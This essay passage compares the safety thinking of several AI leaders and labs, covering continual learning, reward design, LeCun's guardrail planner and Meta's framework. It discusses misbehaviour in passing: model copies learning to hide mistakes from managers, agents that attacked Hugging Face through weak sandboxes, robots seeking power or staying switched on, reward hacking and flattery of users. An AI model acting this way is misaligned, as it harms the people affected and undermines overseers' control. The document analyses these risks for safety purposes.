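These statements are partly compatible. As Amdahl's law implies, AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole very much. The four releases in five weeks were variants of one family with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't necessarily represent four generations of progress. AI may also have become more useful in the weeks after Argon.

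Argon is harder to explain, because Google's safety report in October found no significant acceleration of its research, yet by the end of November Kavukcuoglu was crediting self-improvement for a run of models that began with Argon. Both accounts were useful to Google. If the report had found substantial acceleration, the model would have reached Google's first research threshold, where the framework calls for stronger security and a written safety case. Talking about self-improvement in an interview helps Google look as though it is catching up after falling behind.

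The October report is better evidence of the size of the effect than Kavukcuoglu's interview remarks, because it comes from a formal risk assessment. But his remarks are a good reason to repeat the assessment. The framework allows Google to use its own rate of progress as evidence and doesn't quantify "substantially accelerating", so the company has a lot of freedom in deciding whether it has reached that threshold. If Google set a number and published its rate of progress up to the three models released after Argon, outsiders could judge for themselves.

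## Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence: AI that learns from experience

Hassabis lists continual learning as one of several ideas that may be missing. Two other prominent researchers have founded companies on the view that today's AI is bad at learning, or learns from the wrong source. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. In January 2026, Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) first reported Silver's departure to found Ineffable Intelligence. Both want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

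Given their leaders' theories, both companies are likely to prepare for models that change after release, for example by repeating safety tests. Silver also wants to avoid using human data, so Ineffable has more reason than any scaling lab to worry about badly specified objectives.

### Sutskever's fast learner

Sutskever gave the fullest account of his theory in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More data and computing power reliably gave them a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. But the data for pretraining will run out, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore expects a new age of research, "just with big computers". This is quite a change for someone who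 helped create the GPT models. The outline of Patel's earlier interview with him, recorded while he was at OpenAI, includes the heading "New ideas are overrated".

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people, so they cope badly with situations unlike those they trained on. A coding model may do extremely well on difficult tests, he says, yet fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practises for 100 hours and also does well.

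Sutskever concludes that people have a better general method of learning than models do. He accepts that evolution prepared people for vision and movement, which could explain why they learn those quickly. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He says he has opinions about what the method is but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't assess the most important part of his theory.

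Sutskever does discuss one ingredient, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can tell that they are driving badly without a score from the instructor. Sutskever thinks value functions would mostly make learning faster, and that poor generalisation is the deeper problem.

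If he is right, a superintelligence would still have jobs to learn when it is released, so its release would include a period of trial and error. He compares it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows rather little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In November 2025, he expected such a learner in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

He also predicted that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". A year later, OpenAI's loss figures show little sign of this, and they improved much faster in 2026 than before. That doesn't refute his claim about generalisation, because he expected existing models to keep improving, and a lower loss doesn't show that models learn new jobs as efficiently as people do. But the faster improvement makes it less safe to assume that scaling labs will stop making progress before SSI succeeds.

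### Silver's break with human data

Silver set out his theory in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who supervised his doctorate. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but can't take it far beyond what people already know. They think future agents should learn mainly from their own actions and the consequences, over streams of experience that may last for years.

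AI Directory's summary of Silver's Wired interview includes a thought experiment about this limit. An AI trained only on writings from a time when people believed the Earth was flat would probably insist that it was, because the AI couldn't test reality for itself.

Silver has good evidence that learning without human examples can work. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which he led, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win, and no such rule exists for running a hospital well, so a system that learns to run one by maximising a reward would need a definition of success from another source.

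Ineffable's position on human data is stricter than the 2025 paper's. In that paper, Silver and Sutton use the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors at Sequoia, Ineffable's planned "superlearner" would use no pretraining or imitation. It is supposed to discover everything for itself, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Ineffable has raised $1.1 billion, and its backers include Sovereign AI, a UK government fund.

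### A test of a system that no longer exists

Suppose a lab tests a model in January and finds that it can't help a novice make a weapon, doesn't deceive its users and refuses to break into computers. The lab releases the model in February, and by March its weights have changed as it learned from work in a thousand offices. The January results are still accurate for the version the lab tested, which nobody uses any more.

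Some of the changes will be harmless or welcome, but the lab can't tell which without testing again, and the model keeps learning while the tests run. Google's rule on reassessing updated models has this weakness because reassessment happens after a training run finishes.

Copies that share what they learn make the problem much worse. A company might release 1,000 copies of a model, each in a different job. One might work for a chemical supplier, one in a laboratory and one for a customs broker. Each might learn too little on its own to fail a test of whether it can help with weapons. But if the company merged what the copies had learned every night and gave all of them the result, within a week each copy would know how to order hazardous chemicals, handle them and get them through customs.

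Testing the copies separately before the merge would not reveal this, because no single copy has the dangerous combination. The company could test the merged model instead, but if its tests take 30 days and the copies merge every night, the model will have gone through 30 more merges by the time the results arrive. The copies will also have done 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 days of work, or about 82 years. Much of that experience would overlap, so the model would not learn as much as one person would in 82 years, but it could still learn a great deal.

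Merging can spread bad habits as well as skills. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance per month of learning to hide their mistakes from their managers. If the copies stay separate, about one will pick up the habit each month, and the other customers are unaffected. If they merge, the chance that the habit enters the common pool in a given month is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Merging might then dilute the habit until it disappears, or spread it to every copy. The outcome depends on how the merging works, which neither company has explained.

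Patel put a version of this scenario to Sutskever, pointing out that a model whose copies learned every job and combined the results would in effect become superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use automated AI research as their main sign of runaway progress. A model could become superintelligent in the way Patel described without being good at AI research, so a threshold for that ability might never detect it.

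A lab could slow the process down by collecting experience from all the copies, training a candidate model on it and testing the candidate before anyone uses it. This is close to how companies update models now. It is much safer than merging every night, but it loses much of the appeal of continual learning, because an assistant would have to wait for approval to remember how its employer files invoices. As a compromise, the lab could let each copy learn small, local things immediately and hold back anything it wants to share between copies until it has been tested.

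The lab could test how the model changes as it learns, as well as what it can do on a given day. It would put isolated copies through bad experiences, such as dishonest managers, planted data and tasks that reward cheating, and see how they behave afterwards. Employers assume that an honest trainee will still be honest after learning the job. Sutskever's theory gives some reason to hope for the same in AI, because a model that generalised as robustly as people do might keep its values as it gained new skills. But nobody has built such a model, and the lab would still have to test whether it was that robust.

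### Gradual release, care for sentient life and a cap on power

SSI's original plan was a "straight shot", developing superintelligence without selling weaker products first. Patel objected that engineers rarely make things safe just by thinking about them. Aeroplanes crash less often than they used to, and serious bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

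Gradual release is better than putting a continual learner into every office at once, because it limits the number of copies and gives people time to notice problems. But the comparison with aeroplanes is imperfect, because release itself causes a continual learner to change. An airliner's design stays the same between flights, and corrections to Linux are reviewed before users install them. A slow rollout of a continual learner therefore helps only if somebody keeps checking the model and can stop it learning.

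Sutskever suggests that companies build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this may be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he thinks this may be why they empathize with animals.

Sutskever's argument is speculative. It assumes that the AI would be sentient, which nobody knows how to establish, and that its empathy would develop the way he thinks human empathy did. Even if both assumptions hold, empathy may not be enough. People feel empathy for animals but still farm billions of them, and Sutskever acknowledges that this empathy may not be big enough.

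Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. With 8 billion people and a trillion AIs, people would make up about 0.8% of the total, and with a quadrillion AIs, which Patel also considers possible, about 0.0008%. An AI that cared equally about all sentient beings might give human interests very little weight, so the proposal would not guarantee that people stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion but said it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

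Another problem is how to make an AI care about anything so abstract. Sutskever finds it mysterious that evolution made people care about abstract things. A gene can link pleasure to the smell of food because smell is a simple chemical signal, but people also care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from a lot of information. He once wondered whether evolution marks a fixed location in the brain as the thing to care about. He rejects the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He hasn't said that he has found a way to make an AI care about such things.

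Sutskever also worries that a powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal too single-mindedly. He suggests the answer may be to avoid building an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. People tire of one reward and turn to another, and governments divide power between branches that fight each other. His suggestion is nearly the opposite of Silver's plan, which puts reinforcement learning at the centre.

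His last suggestion is a cap on the power of the strongest AI, though he isn't sure how it would work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something similar. They want labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Such a limit is easier to apply to a fixed model than to one that keeps learning, which could be under the limit at release and over it a month later. For models that keep learning, it might work better to limit the computing power, the number of copies or how much they share.

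Sutskever hopes that competition will also spread power, with different companies' AIs specialising in different kinds of work. Patel replied that the first company with a human-like learner could have copies of it learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. A safety plan shouldn't depend on that intuition, though it may be right.

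### Rewards that people can correct

Silver and Sutton propose a different way to keep a learner on track. The agent takes its rewards from measurements of the world, and feedback from people determines which measurements count. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward might combine steps walked, hours slept and resting heart rate. In a simple version:

R = a × steps + b × sleep − c × heart rate

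Here a, b and c set how much each measurement matters. If the user complains of exhaustion, the system raises b and lowers a, and the agent starts to recommend more rest. In the paper's version, a neural network chooses and combines the measurements, and it is trained with the user's satisfaction as the higher goal.

They argue that this makes it possible to correct a bad objective. Their example is the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth. An agent with adjustable rewards could detect people's alarm and change its goal well before then. They add that a fixed system can't adapt when the world changes, and that experiments in the physical world take time, which might naturally slow self-improvement.

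The proposal improves on a reward that nobody can change, and it should work well when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, such as a fitness assistant recommending too many steps. It works less well when the harm appears late or falls on someone other than the user. For example, a user may be very satisfied with an assistant that makes money by cheating strangers.

The agent may also learn to produce signs of satisfaction without doing what would satisfy an informed user. It could flatter people, hide bad news or encourage them to want things that are easy to provide. Adjusting the lower-level reward doesn't solve this, because the flaw is in the higher-level one. The method therefore needs independent checks on whether users are right to be satisfied, especially if the agent can judge what will please them better than they can.

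Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret. They also suggest that the time needed to gain real-world experience may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement. That brake applies to drug trials, which take years however clever the researcher is, but it is weaker when AI can gain experience quickly inside a computer, as AlphaGo Zero did over five million games.

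### What human text contributes to alignment

Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist who spoke to Transformer, argues that models trained on human text are easier to align because they pick up roughly normal human values from it. If he is right, Ineffable is giving up that advantage by having its AI learn from experience instead.

People leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a driver to hurry to the airport doesn't add that the driver should avoid killing anyone. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people driving, apologising, complaining and suing each other, so it can fill in most of what the request leaves out. A superlearner trained without human text would have to get each of these limits from its rewards or discover it through experience. It might study human writing later, but it could then learn what people value the way a biologist learns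 what ants prefer, without sharing those values.

However, a model can understand human values without acting on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on language models, and Pachocki himself thinks that later training can undermine what a model learned from good examples. Pretraining on text therefore seems to give a model a useful starting point that enough reinforcement learning can wear away. This supports Marblestone's comparison, since a system that learns only by reinforcement would lack that starting point.

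Silver's side can reasonably reply that human text is full of lies, fraud and cruelty, and that a system that had never read any could not copy them. But it could still invent them, and a system that learned deception because it worked would be no safer than one that had read about it. Sutskever says that self-play, in which agents compete with each other, tends to develop a narrow set of skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

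Training without human text would also make the system harder to monitor. OpenAI and Google can monitor their models' written reasoning only because the models learned to reason in human language. Nothing in a superlearner's training would lead it to reason in English, so Ineffable would need another way to find out what its system was planning, and would need it earlier than the scaling labs do.

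Marblestone's argument applies less clearly to SSI, because Sutskever hasn't said how much human text his system will use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes the company's first product as a language model. If so, the product would probably keep some of the benefit of human text.

### What the two companies have published

On its website, Safe Superintelligence says it wants rapid progress in capabilities but promises that safety "always remains ahead". It doesn't explain how anyone would measure this. The company's *Updates* (2025) had two entries, about a $1 billion funding round and the departure of co-founder Daniel Gross. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company had not released any notable models or research papers. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？*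 (2026), a Chinese report from late August, also found no public research.

Ineffable doesn't appear to have published a safety framework either, though this is less certain. The grades below therefore rest mainly on Sutskever's interview and on Silver and Sutton's paper, which came out before Ineffable existed and is not company policy.

| Risk | SSI | Ineffable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Absent | Named only | The paper mentions misuse in passing |
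| Stolen weights | Absent | Absent | Neither founder discusses theft |
| Automated AI research | Named only | Named only | Sutskever would rather build something other than self-improving AI; the paper hopes for a natural brake |
| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Named only | Named only | Sutskever warns about single-minded agents; the paper proposes adjustable rewards but no test |
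| Change after release | Absent | Absent | Both founders want learning to continue, but neither says when to test again |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Absent | Absent | Neither founder proposes safeguards for robots |

The grade for change after release is the strongest evidence against the prediction. Both theories make this risk the most pressing, yet the founders treat continued learning mainly as an advantage. Gradual release and adjustable rewards would both help, but a company couldn't use either to determine when an old safety test is no longer valid.

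The safety ideas the founders discuss match their theories. Sutskever wants to build a fast learner and talks about how to release it. Silver, who wants an agent that maximises rewards, talks about how to correct those rewards. Neither says much about weapons or hacking, which dominate the scaling labs' frameworks.

### Whether silence shows neglect

A lab without products has less to cover in a safety framework, because much of an ordinary framework deals with release and customers can't misuse a model they don't have access to. Ineffable is also very young. It was still putting together its leadership in September 2026, when it gave six senior hires the title of cofounder, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

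SSI may also have research that it doesn't want to reveal. It says it works on safety and capabilities together, and if Sutskever is right that both depend on generalisation, publishing how SSI makes its models safe might help competitors make theirs smarter. NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment after "rare access" to SSI's research, which the announcement describes as a route to powerful and "robustly aligned" AI. But the announcement gives no details about safety, and NVIDIA both invests in SSI and supplies its chips. NVIDIA's confidence is better evidence that SSI's technology is promising than that it is safe.

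These reasons excuse silence about research more than silence about policy. SSI could say who has the authority to stop a training run, which tests a model must pass before release, and when it would repeat those tests, without revealing anything about its methods. Having no products doesn't remove the danger either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI released them. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a superintelligence could be dangerous before its release.

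SSI's silence is also becoming harder to excuse as the company grows. It has raised more than $7 billion, and the deal with NVIDIA is meant to increase its computing power tenfold. In August, one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said that its first model was about to appear. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, and that SSI had found a way to do this without losing information or safety training. Most of this came from investors and unnamed experts, so it is weak evidence about what SSI has built. There is little sign that SSI has released the model since. If it releases a model that changes its own weights and still publishes no rules for retesting it, neglect will be a much more likely explanation for the silence than it is now.

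### A change of mind about releasing AI early

Sutskever told Patel that he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thinks that people, including most AI researchers, can't really imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He compares this to trying to understand when young what it is like to be old and frail. He argues that seeing the AI itself might lead governments to act and competitors to cooperate, which an essay about it won't do. He also expects AI companies to become "much more paranoid" once their systems feel powerful to the people who build them.

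A leader changed his view and said that his company's safety plan might change as a result, which is rare among the labs. His theory of a fast learner also supports changing the plan. A company could in principle keep a finished superintelligence in the laboratory until it was ready, but a system that learns jobs by doing them has to be deployed to learn. However, he said he changed his mind because people need to see AI, and a believer in pure scaling could give the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have long released weaker models partly to let the public prepare.

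It is also unclear how far SSI's plan has changed. Sutskever said only that his new view "may back-propagate into the plans of our company". Eight months later, in their joint announcement, SSI and NVIDIA still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product. An early release of a weaker model would be the first solid evidence of a new plan, but it could also be a response to investors, some of whom are thought to be pressing for a product, according to Globes.

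## Yann LeCun, Meta and AMI Labs: world models with built-in limits

Unlike Sutskever and Silver, who want to change how AI learns, Yann LeCun mainly wants to change the data it learns from. He wants AI to build a world model from video and other sensor data. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and by the end the company was investing billions in language models, which he considers a dead end. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November 2025 that he was leaving. He then founded AMI Labs.

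LeCun's theory should lead a lab to work on the problem of planners with badly specified objectives, and on physical accidents, because he wants these systems to run machines. Unlike most of the other leaders, he proposed a safeguard in the same paper as the technology.

### Why LeCun wants AI to learn from video

In a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun compared how much data a four-year-old and a language model of the time had taken in. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, or roughly 1.1 × 10^15 bytes in total. The model had learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. By this count, the child has seen about 50 times as much data.

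The comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. But LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio. He thinks most human knowledge is non-verbal, such as knowing how far a full glass can tip before it spills, so no amount of text would contain it.

He also expects progress to be slow. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his forecast that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Amodei expects AI to surpass people at almost everything in about the same time. LeCun therefore has much less reason than Amodei to hurry with safety work.

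### How the planner chooses

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states. The actor revises its plan until it can't find one with a lower total score, carries out the first action or two, and starts again from the newly perceived state. Another module stores memories, and a further one sets up the system for each task.

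Engineers have long controlled machines in roughly this way, which they call model-predictive control, but LeCun's system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

In the 2024 version, the cost has two parts. The task cost K measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost G is high for any state that breaks a safety rule. If s(t) is the state at step t and a(t) is the action taken there, the planner chooses the actions that

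minimise K(s(T)) + G(s(1)) + G(s(2)) + … + G(s(T)), where s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

Pred is the world model. The guardrail cost counts at every step because a robot can reach the right place and still hurt someone on the way.

For long tasks, LeCun wants several layers of planning, each with its own guardrails. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top layer might plan to reach the airport and board a flight, while a lower one plans how to find a taxi.

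### A cup of tea and a child in the hallway

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot tea to the living room. The task cost is the number of seconds the delivery takes, or 60 if the tea never arrives. Going through the hallway takes 10 seconds, and going through the dining room takes 25. A small child is sitting in the hallway.

Without a guardrail, the robot picks the hallway because its cost of 10 is the lowest. A guardrail could add 100 to the cost for every second that hot liquid is within a metre of a child. The hallway route would include two such seconds.

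| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Dining room | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The robot now goes through the dining room. If another child were in the way there, it would stay in the kitchen. Nobody had to train it on examples of children in hallways, which is an advantage of the design.

However, the planner adds the guardrail's penalty to its other costs, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. With a penalty of only 5 a second, the hallway's total cost would be 10 + 2 × 5 = 20, and the robot would carry the tea past the child. The designers could forbid such plans outright, but then they would have to decide what the robot does when every available plan breaks a rule, for example when the child crawls up to it in the kitchen.

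### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

The planner is only as good as its world model. LeCun thinks it is a mistake to build a world model by training a system to generate the next frame of a video, as some companies do to build simulators. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, such a system has to predict how every leaf will move, which is impossible and wouldn't help predict where the car will go.

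His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network summarizes what has happened so far as a list of numbers, and another does the same for what happens next. A third tries to predict the second summary from the first, given the action taken. The system never has to draw the leaves, and it predicts better if its summaries leave them out and keep the car's position and speed.

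The networks could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every scene the same summary, a failure LeCun calls collapse. To prevent it, the training also rewards summaries that contain a lot of information about the scene. If the car might turn left or right, an extra variable lets the model predict each possibility separately.

This may well be a better way to learn physics, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 has already used it to guide a robot. But according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), May 2026 preprints from LeCun's own circle showed that current models of this kind were brittle.

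JEPA also creates a safety problem, because a guardrail that reads the summary can't react to anything the summary leaves out. AMI Labs describes its world models as "ignoring unpredictable details". That is sensible for the movement of leaves, but a toddler's next movement is also hard to predict, and the robot must not ignore it. Learning to predict well doesn't by itself teach a system which unpredictable details matter to people, so AMI would have to test whether its summaries keep them.

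### Why LeCun trusts guardrails more than training

LeCun wants AI that is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of text, at a time. Further training can make harmful answers less likely, but the model can still give one without first predicting its effects. LeCun's planner has to predict the consequences of an action before choosing it. A user could still give it a harmful task, but the guardrails would constrain any plan for that task.

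In the 2024 lecture, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun said that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

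This argument has held up poorly because it treats every error as permanent, whereas a reasoning model can detect and correct mistakes. OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks that take people hours. If such a task takes 10,000 tokens, a 1% chance of a permanent error at each token would make success practically impossible.

LeCun's argument about consequences is much stronger and doesn't depend on the formula. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without predicting it "might be dangerous". Reasoning models sometimes write out what an action would lead to, but nothing forces them to reject the action if the result looks bad.

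Even so, LeCun isn't alarmed by today's agents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked.

That last remark describes the danger from planners well. An agent that does exactly what people ask is dangerous whenever they forget to mention something. LeCun would put what they forgot into the guardrails, but people have to write those too, and they could write them as badly as OpenAI built its sandboxes.

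### What should go into the cost module

In the 2022 paper, LeCun calls the part of the cost that engineers write by hand the intrinsic cost. It includes simple drives for a robot, such as avoiding damage and low batteries, and social ones, such as finding human pain unpleasant. He insists that this module must never learn or change, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs so the planner doesn't have to simulate far into the future.

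Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper leaves out the hardest part. He points out that LeCun describes the social drives in a few phrases and never explains how to program them.

Byrnes first objects to the simple drives. A robot that dislikes a low battery might work out that people could refuse to recharge it, and try to secure its own power supply. Removing the battery drive wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot with almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, can pursue it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate. Byrnes can accept that and still expect a conflict, since on his account the robot seeks power only as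 a means to its goal.

He then tries to design the social drives that LeCun suggests. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate, from 1 to 10, whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers could train a neural network on these ratings, freeze it and use it as part of the robot's cost function. But a robot could then score highly by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin so that they praised it constantly. The ratings measure signs of happiness, and the people who wrote the questions didn't foresee this way of producing them.

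The planner would also tend to find mistakes in the frozen network, which may misjudge situations unlike its training examples. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an extremely good score. The critic has the same weakness, because it may underestimate the cost of a plan unlike those in its training.

More search makes this worse. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 100, and the critic's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. If a planner compares 10 plans, the lowest estimate will be about 85 on average. If a more capable planner compares a million, the lowest will be about 51. The more capable planner gets no better plan and underestimates its cost by much more.

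### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfect guardrail depends on the world model's predictions. LeCun acknowledges that the model may be inaccurate because of limits on its data, computing power or ability to represent the world.

Suppose the child is now in the next room and might crawl into the hallway. If the chance of that is p, the hallway has an average cost of 10 + 200p, which is less than the dining room's 25 when p is below 7.5%. If the world model estimated the chance at 5% when it was really 20%, the robot would take the hallway.

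LeCun's lecture includes the option of planning for the worst case, which treats even a small chance of harm as if it were certain. That would protect the child, but the robot might never leave the kitchen, because a child could also crawl into the dining room. The designers would have to decide how much risk to accept, and they could only do that well if the world model's probabilities were reliable.

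### Fixed costs in a system that keeps learning

Freezing the intrinsic cost stops the system from corrupting it, but any flaw in it remains until people replace the module. Silver and Sutton instead propose rewards that adjust when users complain. That works better if the designers got the objective wrong, but LeCun's design is safer against an agent that learns to manipulate its users.

It is also unclear how fixed LeCun's guardrails would be. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum:

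IC(s) = u1 × IC1(s) + u2 × IC2(s) + … + uk × ICk(s)

The individual costs never change, but another module sets their weights, u, for each task. If that module lowered the penalty for hot tea near children from 100 to 5, the robot would use the hallway again. The 2024 lecture describes guardrails as immutable, but this only helps if their weights are immutable too.

A commenter on Byrnes's post said the cost module might be harder to fool because it would read the world model's summaries rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that the summaries would change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. A number that once stood for the distance to the nearest person might later stand for something else, and the guardrail would then protect the wrong thing. The commenter suggested having the world model learn very slowly, perhaps changing little over five years. That might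 work, but it would give up most of the benefit of a system that learns.

A larger gap in the paper comes from how the system learns skills. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the system train a fast policy to copy the planner's decisions, much as a person stops thinking about each movement after learning to drive. The policy then picks actions without using the world model or the cost.

A robot that had practised carrying tea might therefore stop checking its guardrails. It would usually behave well because it had copied plans that obeyed them, but nothing would stop it if a child sat somewhere new and its practised movements became unsafe. Its safety would then depend on training, which LeCun considers inadequate for language models. The robot could check each quick action against the guardrails before moving. This would lose some of the speed it gained from practice, but that seems well worth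 it for a machine near people.

### What LeCun's side can reply

LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. His 2024 lecture, given ten months after Byrnes's post, separates the guardrails from the task more clearly, but his account of the architecture still contains no formula for recognising that a person is being harmed.

The LessWrong post *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) partly defends the design, proposing to add an "altruism controller" to the hierarchical version of JEPA. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but notes that training a language model with human feedback is not either. That comparison is fair, and Byrnes himself points out one advantage the design has over a language model. Engineers would know which part contains the world model and which part judges outcomes, so they could inspect or change each separately.

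Byrnes also rejects the defense that a paper about a long-term vision may leave such details for later. He compares it to a proposal to engineer a new intelligent species that has only a few vague sentences on how to make the species care about people. He says we would want that problem solved before any other work went ahead, because otherwise researchers might find out how to build the species first.

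"Safe by design" is more convincing when a sensor can measure what the guardrail limits, such as the pressure in a boiler or the force of a robot's arm. A planner that respects such a limit is safer than a chatbot trained to be careful. No sensor can detect deception, so a guardrail against deceiving customers would itself be a trained network, with much the same weaknesses as the training that LeCun wants to replace.

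### Meta's framework before and after LeCun

As Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun followed a different roadmap from the company's. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes how the gap widened as Meta put billions into language models and its own Llama series. This raises the question of whether Meta's safety work followed LeCun's roadmap or the company's.

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, while LeCun was still there. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky to release*, it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. These are the usual dangers of people misusing a capable language model, and the framework did not cover risks from planners or robots. It was based on Meta's products rather than its chief scientist's theory. That isn't very surprising, because LeCun thinks people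 exaggerate the dangers of AI, and a framework based on his views might have covered few risks.

Zuckerberg's aims are a better guide. He had talked of making general AI openly available. But in a 2025 manifesto quoted in Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, he reported "early glimpses of self-improvement" in Meta's models and said the company must be careful about what it open-sources. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire its head, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation lab. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since he arrived (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

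Meta dated the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the day before that release. The main changes were these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Risks under study | None of the two added later | Nuclear and radiological weapons; physical autonomy |
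| Main test for a dangerous model | It could "uniquely enable" a threat | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Response at the High level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response at the Critical level | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

A model can now reach the High level more easily, but the required response is less strict. Meta may continue developing a Critical model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so development could still halt in practice. Meta has to secure a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which is a strange limit for the most dangerous category.

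The new section on loss of control fits Zuckerberg's interest in self-improvement. Meta looks for models that could do the work of a senior research engineer, or for AI progress well above historical rates. One sign of such progress, Meta suggests, would be models reaching the top scores on new benchmarks within six months, in several fields and at least twice in each field over 18 months. That sign depends heavily on how hard the benchmarks are. Meta also tests whether a model can recognise a test or evade its monitors. But three rival companies already had thresholds for automated research, so Meta might have added its own regardless of what Zuckerberg believed.

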